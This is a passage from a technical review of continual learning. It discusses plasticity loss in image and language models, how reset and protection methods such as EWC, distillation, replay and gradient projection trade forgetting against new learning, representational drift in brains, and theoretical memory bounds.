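The second row is the most informative. Raising the effective rank never preserved plasticity unless the weights were also kept small. The last row is Prakash and colleagues' own method, designed to keep the curvature from collapsing.

I would not go as far as their title. Saying that a loss has almost no usable curvature is close to saying that the network learns slowly, so it is unsurprising that the two occur together. The more useful question is what flattens the loss. Their remedy changes the weights and the features as well as the curvature, so its success doesn't show which change was responsible.

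The table's results also conflict with two findings by Dohare and colleagues: that continual backpropagation fully solved the CIFAR-100 problem, and that L2 regularization kept the ImageNet network learning for 5,000 tasks. Tuning may explain the conflict, since these methods are so sensitive to their settings. Still, it means that only the newest remedy has succeeded consistently, and that remedy has been tested the least by other researchers.

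### Do language models wear out?

Wider networks lose less plasticity. In Dohare and colleagues' permuted MNIST experiments, networks with 100 units per layer lost the most, and networks with 10,000 still lost some. Lyle and colleagues widened an image network until it filled a graphics processor's memory, which reduced the loss but did not eliminate it.

In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) ran the most direct test on language. They trained models of 5 million to 314 million weights (excluding token embeddings) on eight languages in rotation, 5 billion tokens at a time. After each full cycle, they trained a copy of the model on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese, which was not in the rotation, and measured how fast the copy's loss fell.

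At first, more training on other languages made the larger models better at learning Vietnamese. Then the trend reversed. The two smallest models got worse from the first cycle on, while the 83-million-weight model began to decline only after the seventh. Across sizes, the turning point roughly followed

T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ · P^0.83

where P is the number of weights and T counts turns of 5 billion tokens. Doubling the model therefore delays the decline by less than a factor of two, about 1.8. For a billion weights the formula gives about 1.8 trillion tokens, and for 7 billion about 9 trillion. This fits the overtraining results from the last section, where the smaller OLMo model suffered and the larger one did not. By the same formula, an 8-billion-weight model would turn at about 10 trillion tokens, and Llama-3-8B trained on about 15 trillion.

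That last figure extrapolates a curve fitted to eight small models to 25 times the size of the largest, so it is a reason to run the experiment and little more. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues also compared each model with itself after the first cycle, not with a fresh model. Their results show that the ability to learn peaks and then declines, but a model past its peak may still learn Vietnamese far better than one starting from random weights. The changes were also small. The 314-million-weight model's best score was a little over 1.5% better than its score after one cycle.

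Models of up to 27 million weights also declined when all eight languages were mixed together throughout training, so rotating the languages did not cause the decline. The largest of these models declined later with mixed languages than with rotation.

None of the symptoms reliably tracked the loss of plasticity. More than 95% of the units in one layer of the 53-million-weight model went dormant, but the 12-million-weight model, which lost the most plasticity of the three examined closely, showed no rise in dormant units after the fifth cycle. In the 106-million-weight model, the average weight got smaller for a dozen cycles while learning got worse. Some attention heads attended almost evenly to everything, or to almost nothing, but these did not track the decline either.

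For ordinary fine-tuning, which adds only a few tasks after pretraining, Dohare and colleagues don't expect methods like theirs to make much difference.

### What the remedies do to old tasks

Continual backpropagation scores each unit by its use on current data, so it can reset units that old tasks still need. Suppose the new task never activates such a unit. Under plain training, the unit would hardly change, as in Masip and colleagues' best case. Under continual backpropagation, its score drops by 1% with every update, falling below a hundredth of its old value after about 460 updates, and the unit becomes a candidate for reset. Dohare and colleagues say that the method in its current form does not tackle forgetting. Their CIFAR-100 experiment couldn't have revealed any, because the old classes stayed in the training data.

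Jučas (2025) tested this directly in a bachelor's thesis, *Evaluating Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks Trained with Continual Backpropagation*. Networks with three layers of 400 units learned 2,500 versions of permuted MNIST, training once on each of 10,000 images per version. The first version returned every 100 tasks. At the replacement rate Jučas used, continual backpropagation resets about 40 units per layer in each task, a tenth of the layer, though it can reset the same unit more than once.

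Continual backpropagation forgot more than plain training, Adam, L2 regularization and shrink-and-perturb, both in the first 40 tasks and over the long run. Even after the first task had returned 25 times, it forgot that task as quickly as before, while plain training and Adam got better at retaining it. Those two had become much worse at learning, and a network that learns less also overwrites less, so some of their better retention may reflect lost plasticity. Shrink-and-perturb and L2 regularization best balanced learning and retention on tasks seen only once. They benefited less than plain training from repeated tasks, probably because steadily shrinking the weights toward zero weakens those the current task doesn't reinforce.

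Jučas also measured drift in the hidden layers, using CKA and a Procrustes score. The methods whose activations for the first task moved furthest forgot it fastest. The distance the weights moved did not predict how fast they forgot, as in the frozen-feature experiments near the start of this report.

Gentler resets reduced the damage. Replacing only half of a chosen unit's weights kept all the plasticity and slightly reduced forgetting. Shrinking the unit's weights and adding noise preserved old tasks much better but lost some plasticity. Lowering the decay rate η helped a lot with the repeated task. Jučas attributes this to past usefulness counting for more, but a lower η makes it count for less in the formula, so the reason is unclear. The finding suggests that the choice of units matters as well as the number of resets. These results come from one thesis on one simple benchmark, and the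 experiments would be worth repeating on photographs or text.

Dohare and colleagues suggest scoring units by their usefulness over a much longer period. Another option is to combine resets with a method that maintains performance on old tasks, such as replay. Van der Veldt and colleagues compare the resets to the turnover of synapses in the brain, which on its own would gradually erase what an animal had learned. They argue that with maintenance added, a network could keep its performance on an old task while its representations of that task continued to change, which is drift in the strict sense neuroscientists use.

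## What protecting old tasks does to drift and to new learning

Resetting units keeps a network able to learn but can make it forget old tasks. Methods that protect old tasks run the opposite risk, because each restricts what can change while the network learns. Some limit changes to the weights or the outputs, while others prevent changes along certain directions in each layer or freeze whole blocks of parameters. The choice of what to restrict limits how far the old representations can drift, and it may also limit how well the network learns the next task.

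### Anchoring the weights

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), the form of weight anchoring described earlier, penalizes moving each weight i away from its old value, in proportion to the weight's importance Fᵢ to the old task and an overall strength λ. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, derived the penalty from Bayes' rule. All the information the old data provide about the weights is in a probability distribution over weight settings, and learning the new task should start from that distribution. Nobody can compute it exactly for a real network, so Kirkpatrick and colleagues approximate it with a bell curve centered on the old weights, narrow for the weights that the old answers depend on and wide for the rest. The Fisher information Fᵢ sets how narrow the curve is for weight i. Researchers estimate it from squared gradients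 on old examples, and Ramasesh and colleagues found that 200 images were enough on CIFAR-10.

The two-feature example from earlier sections shows why the importances matter. The old input never activates the second feature, so F is 1 for the first weight and 0 for the second. EWC therefore leaves the second weight free, and training ends at (1, −2), which gives the correct output for both inputs. With λ = 1 and a loss of half the squared error, a penalty that anchored both weights equally would end at (0.52, −0.64). The output for the new input would then be −0.2 instead of −1, and the output for the old input would be 0.52 instead of 1.

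Kirkpatrick and colleagues saw the same thing on shuffled handwritten digits. Equal anchoring slowed forgetting, but the network couldn't learn the next shuffle properly. EWC learned it and kept the old one. They also trained a program on ten Atari games in turn, counting human-level play of one game as 1 point. Without EWC the total stayed below 1, and with it the program learned several games. (The program also had a few weights reserved for each game and a store of recent play, so the penalty was not its only protection.)

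EWC rates each weight separately, which is a weakness when the old task depends on a combination of weights. If the old input's features were (0.71, 0.71) instead of (1, 0), F would be 0.5 for both weights, and EWC would reduce to equal anchoring, even though the old task would still depend on only one direction, a combination of the two weights.

A network whose important weights stay fixed should represent old inputs much as it did before. Van der Veldt and colleagues therefore class weight anchoring as incompatible with drift, and they cite an experiment in which responses to old tasks stayed fairly stable.

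### Holding the answers still

Li and Hoiem (2016), in *Learning without Forgetting*, constrain the outputs and leave the weights free to move. Their method, a form of output distillation, needs no old data. They run the new task's images through the old network and record the probabilities that its old head gives. They add a head for the new task and train it alone until it stops improving. Then they train the whole network on the new labels, plus a second loss that keeps the old head's answers close to the recorded ones:

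L = L_new − λ · Σ p′ᵢ log q′ᵢ

Here p′ and q′ are the recorded and current probabilities after softening, which means raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results so they add up to 1. With T = 2, recorded probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 become 0.70, 0.22 and 0.07, so the probabilities the old network gave to wrong answers have more effect on the loss.

Li and Hoiem's method holds the old outputs fixed, but only on new images. If the old task was recognizing birds and the new one is reading house numbers, the old outputs are recorded on pictures of house numbers, which the old task never used. Li and Hoiem accept this and regard joint training on all the data as an upper limit on their method's performance. Another group independently developed a nearly identical method and concluded that old data were necessary. Li and Hoiem think the choice of tasks explains the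 disagreement, because they went from a large dataset to small ones and the other group did the reverse.

Li and Hoiem's method lets the representations within a layer change freely as long as the old head still gives the same answers. Less Forgetting Learning instead freezes the old head and penalizes change in the shared representation. Li and Hoiem's method did better on new tasks in their comparison, an early sign that constraining a representation hinders new learning more than constraining the outputs computed from it.

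Replay trains the network on stored examples with their correct labels, using the ordinary loss, which doesn't depend on the old weights or activations. If the lower layers change how they represent an old input, replay trains the upper layers to adjust to the change. Van der Veldt and colleagues describe this as tracking the drift. They expect output distillation to allow drift too, because it amounts to replay with another network's answers as the labels.

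### Keeping updates out of old directions

*Gradient Projection Memory for Continual Learning* (Saha, Garg and Roy, 2021) avoids EWC's weakness by protecting directions instead of individual weights. The method relies on the fact that the gradient for a layer's weights always lies in the span of the layer's inputs, as in the linear models earlier in this report.

1. After a task, run a sample of its images through the network and collect the inputs to each layer in a table R.
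2. Find the directions in which those inputs are largest, and keep the smallest number k that accounts for a share ε of the table, so that ‖R_k‖² ≥ ε‖R‖². Store them as the columns of a matrix M.
3. On the next task, subtract from every gradient g its part along the stored directions: g ← g − gMMᵀ.
4. After that task, add whatever new directions its own inputs need.

In the two-feature example, M holds only the direction (1, 0). Every update then changes only the second weight, so the readout moves in a straight line from (1, 0) to (1, −2) and the old output stays at exactly 1. The stored directions protect the old task from the first step, which the reference gradient in Gradient Episodic Memory does not.

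The method allows little drift. If ε were 1 and every layer were protected, old inputs would keep producing the same activations in every layer. *Task-Agnostic Federated Continual Learning via Replay-Free Gradient Projection* (2025) also concludes that later updates hardly alter the old representations. Van der Veldt and colleagues nonetheless class such methods as compatible with drift, citing a test by Anthes and colleagues in which responses changed while performance held. This category is probably too broad, because a method that protects only the directions an old readout uses leaves the rest of the layer free to change, while one that protects everything the old inputs activate does not.

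Saha and colleagues compared their method with EWC and with replay from a store of about the same size, using a separate head for each task. The table's accuracies just after learning are approximate values calculated from their final accuracies and backward transfer.

| Method | CIFAR-100, 10 tasks: just after learning | At the end | MiniImageNet, 20 tasks: just after learning | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
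| EWC | 71% | 68.8% | 63% | 52.0% |
| Replay | 77% | 71.7% | 66% | 58.9% |
| Gradient projection | 72% | 72.5% | 60% | 60.4% |
| Joint training | – | 79.6% | – | 69.5% |

Gradient projection learned each new task about five points less well than replay did, but it forgot nothing. It finished ahead because replay's later forgetting outweighed its advantage in learning.

The protected directions also accumulate as the network learns more tasks. After five dissimilar tasks (photographs, digits, house numbers, letters and clothing), they took up 78% of the available space. Once they fill it, the network can learn nothing more. Lowering ε leaves more room but causes more forgetting. *Continual Learning with Scaled Gradient Projection* (2023) allows reduced steps along the old directions, which helps when a new task needs the same features as an old one.

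### Separate parameters for each task

A network can also avoid forgetting by never changing what it has learned. Rusu, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2016), in *Progressive Neural Networks*, start a complete new network, called a column, for every task and freeze all the earlier ones. Layer i of column k computes

hᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾ = f(Wᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾ hᵢ₋₁⁽ᵏ⁾ + Σ_{j<k} Uᵢ⁽ᵏʲ⁾ hᵢ₋₁⁽ʲ⁾)

The first term is an ordinary layer. The sum adds the previous layer's activations from every older column through trainable connections U, and f is the activation function. New columns take input from old ones but never change them, so old representations cannot drift.

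Freezing the old column did not stop the network from learning, since the new column could still be trained. Rusu and colleagues tested this on versions of the video game Pong with the picture flipped, recolored or covered in noise. They scored each network by its average performance during training, as a percentage of a fresh network's. Two-column networks averaged 209%, and fine-tuning a whole pretrained network averaged 181%. Freezing a pretrained network and training only its output layer averaged 35%, so the old features alone were far from enough.

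One drawback is that the number of weights grows with every task, although the network used only a fraction of each new column, and a smaller fraction as columns accumulated. Another is that someone has to identify the task at test time so that the right column is used.

### Twenty image tasks and eighteen cognitive tasks

Van der Veldt and colleagues relied largely on argument to predict which methods would allow drift. Si and Qin tested the prediction directly. They trained the ResNet-18 described earlier on its 20 tasks of ImageNet photographs, with separate runs for plain training, EWC, learning without forgetting and replay. They trained ten networks for each condition. Replay used a generous store of 300 images for every old class.

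Plain training learned each task but rapidly lost the earlier ones. EWC, with a separate penalty for each old task and λ set at 500,000, left the representations of task 1 nearly unchanged, but the network learned later tasks poorly. Learning without forgetting retained more than plain training but less than EWC, and its representations drifted at an intermediate rate. Replay retained the old tasks best, but its representations still changed steadily, and the activations for the same task-1 images grew less alike with every task in between. Because accuracy on task 1 stayed high, this is drift in the neuroscientists' strict sense as well as in the wider one.

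Under replay, the relations among the images lasted better than the activations. In the last three of the network's four stages, CKA between neighboring checkpoints was between 0.87 and 0.97, and after 19 further tasks it was still between about 0.68 and 0.80. The task-1 classes also stayed in visible clusters, though the clusters moved and changed shape. In the first stage, CKA between neighboring checkpoints was only about 0.64, with large differences from one network to the next. Si and Qin don't explain why. Early layers are usually the steadiest, and a few dominant directions can lower CKA, so the low score may reflect how CKA works more than how much the layer changed.

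Their second system was a recurrent network of 256 units, which learned 18 tasks adapted from studies of animal cognition. In each trial the network received a signal to hold still, then one or more directions to look at, then sometimes a delay, and then had to respond. A separate input told it which rule applied. With plain training it fell to near chance on almost every earlier task. With 300 stored trials per task, nearly every score stayed at 95% or above. The few exceptions included tasks that required responding toward a signal, tested just after the network had learned to respond away from it, so that similar inputs required opposite answers.

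Here too the network kept its performance while its activity changed. The correlation between activity over a whole trial at two checkpoints fell steadily as more tasks separated them, reaching 0.59 at 17 tasks. Each unit's average activity was more stable (about 0.63) than its pattern over time (about 0.43).

These comparisons can't show that holding a representation still harms learning, because the methods differ in many ways at once. Si and Qin therefore kept replay and added a penalty on movement:

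L = L_replay + λₐ · average of ‖r(x) − r₁(x)‖² / average of ‖r₁(x)‖²

r₁(x) is the activation that image x produced just after task 1, and r(x) is the current one. The penalty covered task-1 images only, in the last two stages. As λₐ rose, drift shrank and accuracy on task 1 stayed where it was, but average accuracy on newly introduced tasks fell. The replay was already protecting task 1, so the penalty bought no extra retention and still cost new learning.

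This is the best evidence so far that suppressing drift reduces plasticity, but Si and Qin caution that the penalty changes the whole optimization problem and may restrict the network in ways unrelated to drift. A different penalty might suppress drift with less loss of plasticity. Si and Qin also did not match the four methods for retention, new learning or distance moved by the weights, so the comparison can't rank the methods. With a lower λ, EWC would presumably allow more drift and more new learning, and the 71% it reached just after learning in Saha and colleagues' test suggests that it need not severely impair learning. In all the image tests, the network received the identity of the task it faced, and Si and Qin never varied the task order. In the recurrent network, EWC and distillation worked too unreliably to be worth comparing.

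Their distillation result doesn't necessarily conflict with the Kim and Han experiments, where most distillation methods froze their features on ImageNet. Four of the five methods that froze their features also penalized or limited change in the features themselves, while learning without forgetting constrains only the outputs.

### Drift in brains

Animals function despite considerable drift in their neural activity. Neuroscientists can now record the same neurons for weeks or months, and van der Veldt and colleagues review findings of drift in rodents, monkeys, songbirds, humans and zebrafish. Even so, the information that researchers can read from a large population of neurons often stays comparatively stable. Some representations drift little. Bats flying fixed routes keep very stable maps of space, and some face-selective neurons in monkeys keep their preferences for months.

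Drift is slowest in brain regions near the senses and muscles, and fastest in the hippocampus, a region involved in recent memories. Van der Veldt and colleagues suggest that each region inherits the drift of the regions feeding it and adds some of its own. In a strictly layered network, drift should then be greatest at the output, which is roughly what Si and Qin found in their image network. Motor regions don't fit this pattern. The review attributes this to the brain not being strictly layered, since sensory and motor regions also receive connections from higher ones.

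The cause of the drift is less clear. Synapses turn over all the time, even when the animal is learning nothing, and learning changes them as well. The review proposes that drift is what remains as the brain keeps repairing old skills against both kinds of change. Consistent with this, re-exposing animals to a familiar place speeds up drift, and drift slows with age, as synaptic turnover does. The evidence conflicts on the main question here, whether new learning speeds up or slows drift. In a study of artificial networks, learning extra tasks sped up the drift of old representations, while in mice, exploring new environments slowed it.

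On this account, drift is a by-product that replay and distillation permit, and van der Veldt and colleagues see no obvious way in which it helps a network remember. If so, adding drift to a network that forgets would not stop it forgetting. Some neuroscientists think drift is useful, perhaps as a search for sparser and more robust ways of producing the same behavior. Si and Qin's penalty experiment doesn't decide between these views, because the weight changes needed for new tasks might produce drift whether or not it is useful. Deciding would take an experiment that varies drift while holding retention, new learning and weight movement constant.

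### Is the trade-off forced?

Joint training is the usual reason for thinking that protecting old tasks need not hinder new learning. One network trained on all the tasks together often does well on every one of them, as in Saha and colleagues' tests, so one set of weights can serve all the tasks. The difficulty is finding those weights without the old data, which raises the question of how much a learner must carry forward from its old tasks.

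Knoblauch, Husain and Diethe (2020), in *Optimal Continual Learning has Perfect Memory and is NP-hard*, treat each task as a set of acceptable weight settings. A learner that never forgets has to stay inside the overlap of all the sets so far. In the two-feature example, every readout whose first weight is 1 solves the old task. If a network stores only its current readout, (1, 0), it has no record that the second weight is free, and the next task might need (1, −2) or (1, 5). A future task might require any acceptable setting, so the learner must in general keep track of all of them. Knoblauch and colleagues call this perfect memory. They also prove that finding a point in the overlap is NP-hard, even for linear models that need only keep their errors below a limit, so no known algorithm does it quickly in every case.

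They argue that this explains why replay tends to beat weight anchoring. Stored examples approximate the old sets directly, while a penalty relies on a guess about their shape. In linear regression, the EWC penalty would equal the old loss up to a constant if EWC kept the full table of feature products for every pair of weights, and this table would not grow with the number of tasks. But for a million weights the table would have a trillion entries, and in a deep network the old loss isn't quadratic.

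A bound on memory comes from Chen, Papadimitriou and Peng (2022), in *Memory Bounds for Continual Learning*. They assume that one rule fits all the tasks, so there is no conflict between them. Even so, for some families of rules, a learner that sees k tasks once each needs memory of order

k · d · b / ε

bits, where d measures how rich the family of rules is, b is the size of one data point in bits and ε is the permitted error. Memory grows in proportion to the number of tasks, so the learner saves essentially nothing over keeping a separate model for each.

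A simplified version of their construction shows why. Suppose each of 100 tasks gives the ten valid codes for a different door, with every example labeled "valid". A learner can answer "valid" to everything without making a mistake until a last task picks one of those doors and shows a great many codes that don't open it. The learner must then reject those codes and still accept that door's ten. Because it couldn't know which door would come up, it needed to store all 1,000 valid codes. Storing the rejected codes instead would take just as much memory.

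A learner that can go through all the tasks a second time already knows which door matters and needs only ten codes. Chen, Papadimitriou and Peng prove that repetition helps in general. With c passes, a suitable algorithm needs memory of order (k/ε)^(2/c) · d · b, apart from smaller factors. For k = 100 tasks and an error ε of 1%, k/ε is 10,000, and with eight passes the factor (k/ε)^(2/c) is only 10. They see this as support for replay, which lets a learner revisit a little of its past.

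Other proofs state the limits as lists of things no learner can have together. *Context Channel Capacity* (2026) lists zero forgetting, learning tasks strictly one after another, and a fixed number of parameters, and sorts methods by which of the three they relax. *Functional compatibility as a determinant of persistent neural learning* (2026) has a longer list, which includes exact recall of unlimited unrelated information with a fixed memory, and exact adaptation to directly incompatible goals. I find the general statements hard to dispute, but I am much less convinced by how they are applied to real networks. *Context Channel Capacity*, for example, reports that EWC scored 18.9% on Split MNIST against 18.7% for plain training, and attributes this to exhausted capacity. But mixed training has already shown that a network of ordinary size can learn the same ten digits. The score shows that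 training with EWC's penalty did not find such a solution when classes arrived in pairs.

These proofs also all concern the worst case, in which the next task may be anything. Real tasks usually resemble one another, and how much that helps depends on how far they differ. Chakraborty and Raghavan (2025) argue in *On Understanding of the Dynamics of Model Capacity in Continual Learning* that a network's ability to represent new tasks shrinks as those tasks differ more from the old ones, whatever the architecture or training method.

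The most direct way to ease the trade-off between stability and plasticity is to let the network grow. DER, the expandable network in Kim and Han's comparison, improved on both. However, extra size alone does not guarantee such gains. Saha and colleagues compared gradient projection with published results for expanding networks on 20 small tasks, each made up of five related CIFAR-100 classes.

| Method | Accuracy | Size relative to one network |
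|---|---|---|
| A separate network for each task | 61.0% | 20 |
| Progressive networks | 50.8% | 2.7 |
| APD (shared weights plus small additions for each task) | 56.8% | 1.3 |
| Gradient projection | 57.7% | 1 |

Progressive networks were nearly three times the size of the gradient-projection network and scored seven points lower. A likely reason, given by Li and Hoiem, is that new parameters start from scratch and need plenty of data, which small tasks don't provide.

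More recent methods try to keep these gains with smaller networks. *Grow, Assess, Compress* (2026) adds parameters only when a task needs them, and reports leading accuracy on CIFAR-100 with far fewer parameters than networks that grow at every step. Liu and colleagues add a trainable branch beside each frozen convolutional layer (a layer that applies the same small filter across an image) and merge it back after training. Merging doesn't change the output because the layers are linear. If the old weights are W and the branch's are B, then Wx + Bx = (W + B)x. The merged network is no larger than the original, so ordinary fine-tuning could in principle have reached the same weights, but adding the branch changes which weights training reaches.

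The layers to freeze were chosen by experiment. A ResNet-18 was trained without labels on part of CIFAR-100 and then on the rest, and tested with linear probes. Freezing everything gave 51.7% accuracy on old classes and 36.5% on new ones, while fine-tuning everything gave 47.4% and 42.9%. Freezing only the batch normalization layers gave 49.7% and 41.4%, the best average of the combinations tried. The gains were small, but accuracy was 2.3 points higher on old classes than with full fine-tuning and only 1.5 points lower on new ones, so some of the forgetting was avoidable with little loss in new learning.

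However large a network is, it must give up an old answer if the same input now requires a new one and it has no information about which task applies. Giving up the old answer may be correct. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) argues that a drop on an old problem is a failure of stability only if the lost ability was still useful. By that standard, protection that keeps accumulating and never relaxes is also a fault. A robot that learned to open one kind of jar should keep the skill while such jars are around, but should be able to overwrite it once the lids have changed.
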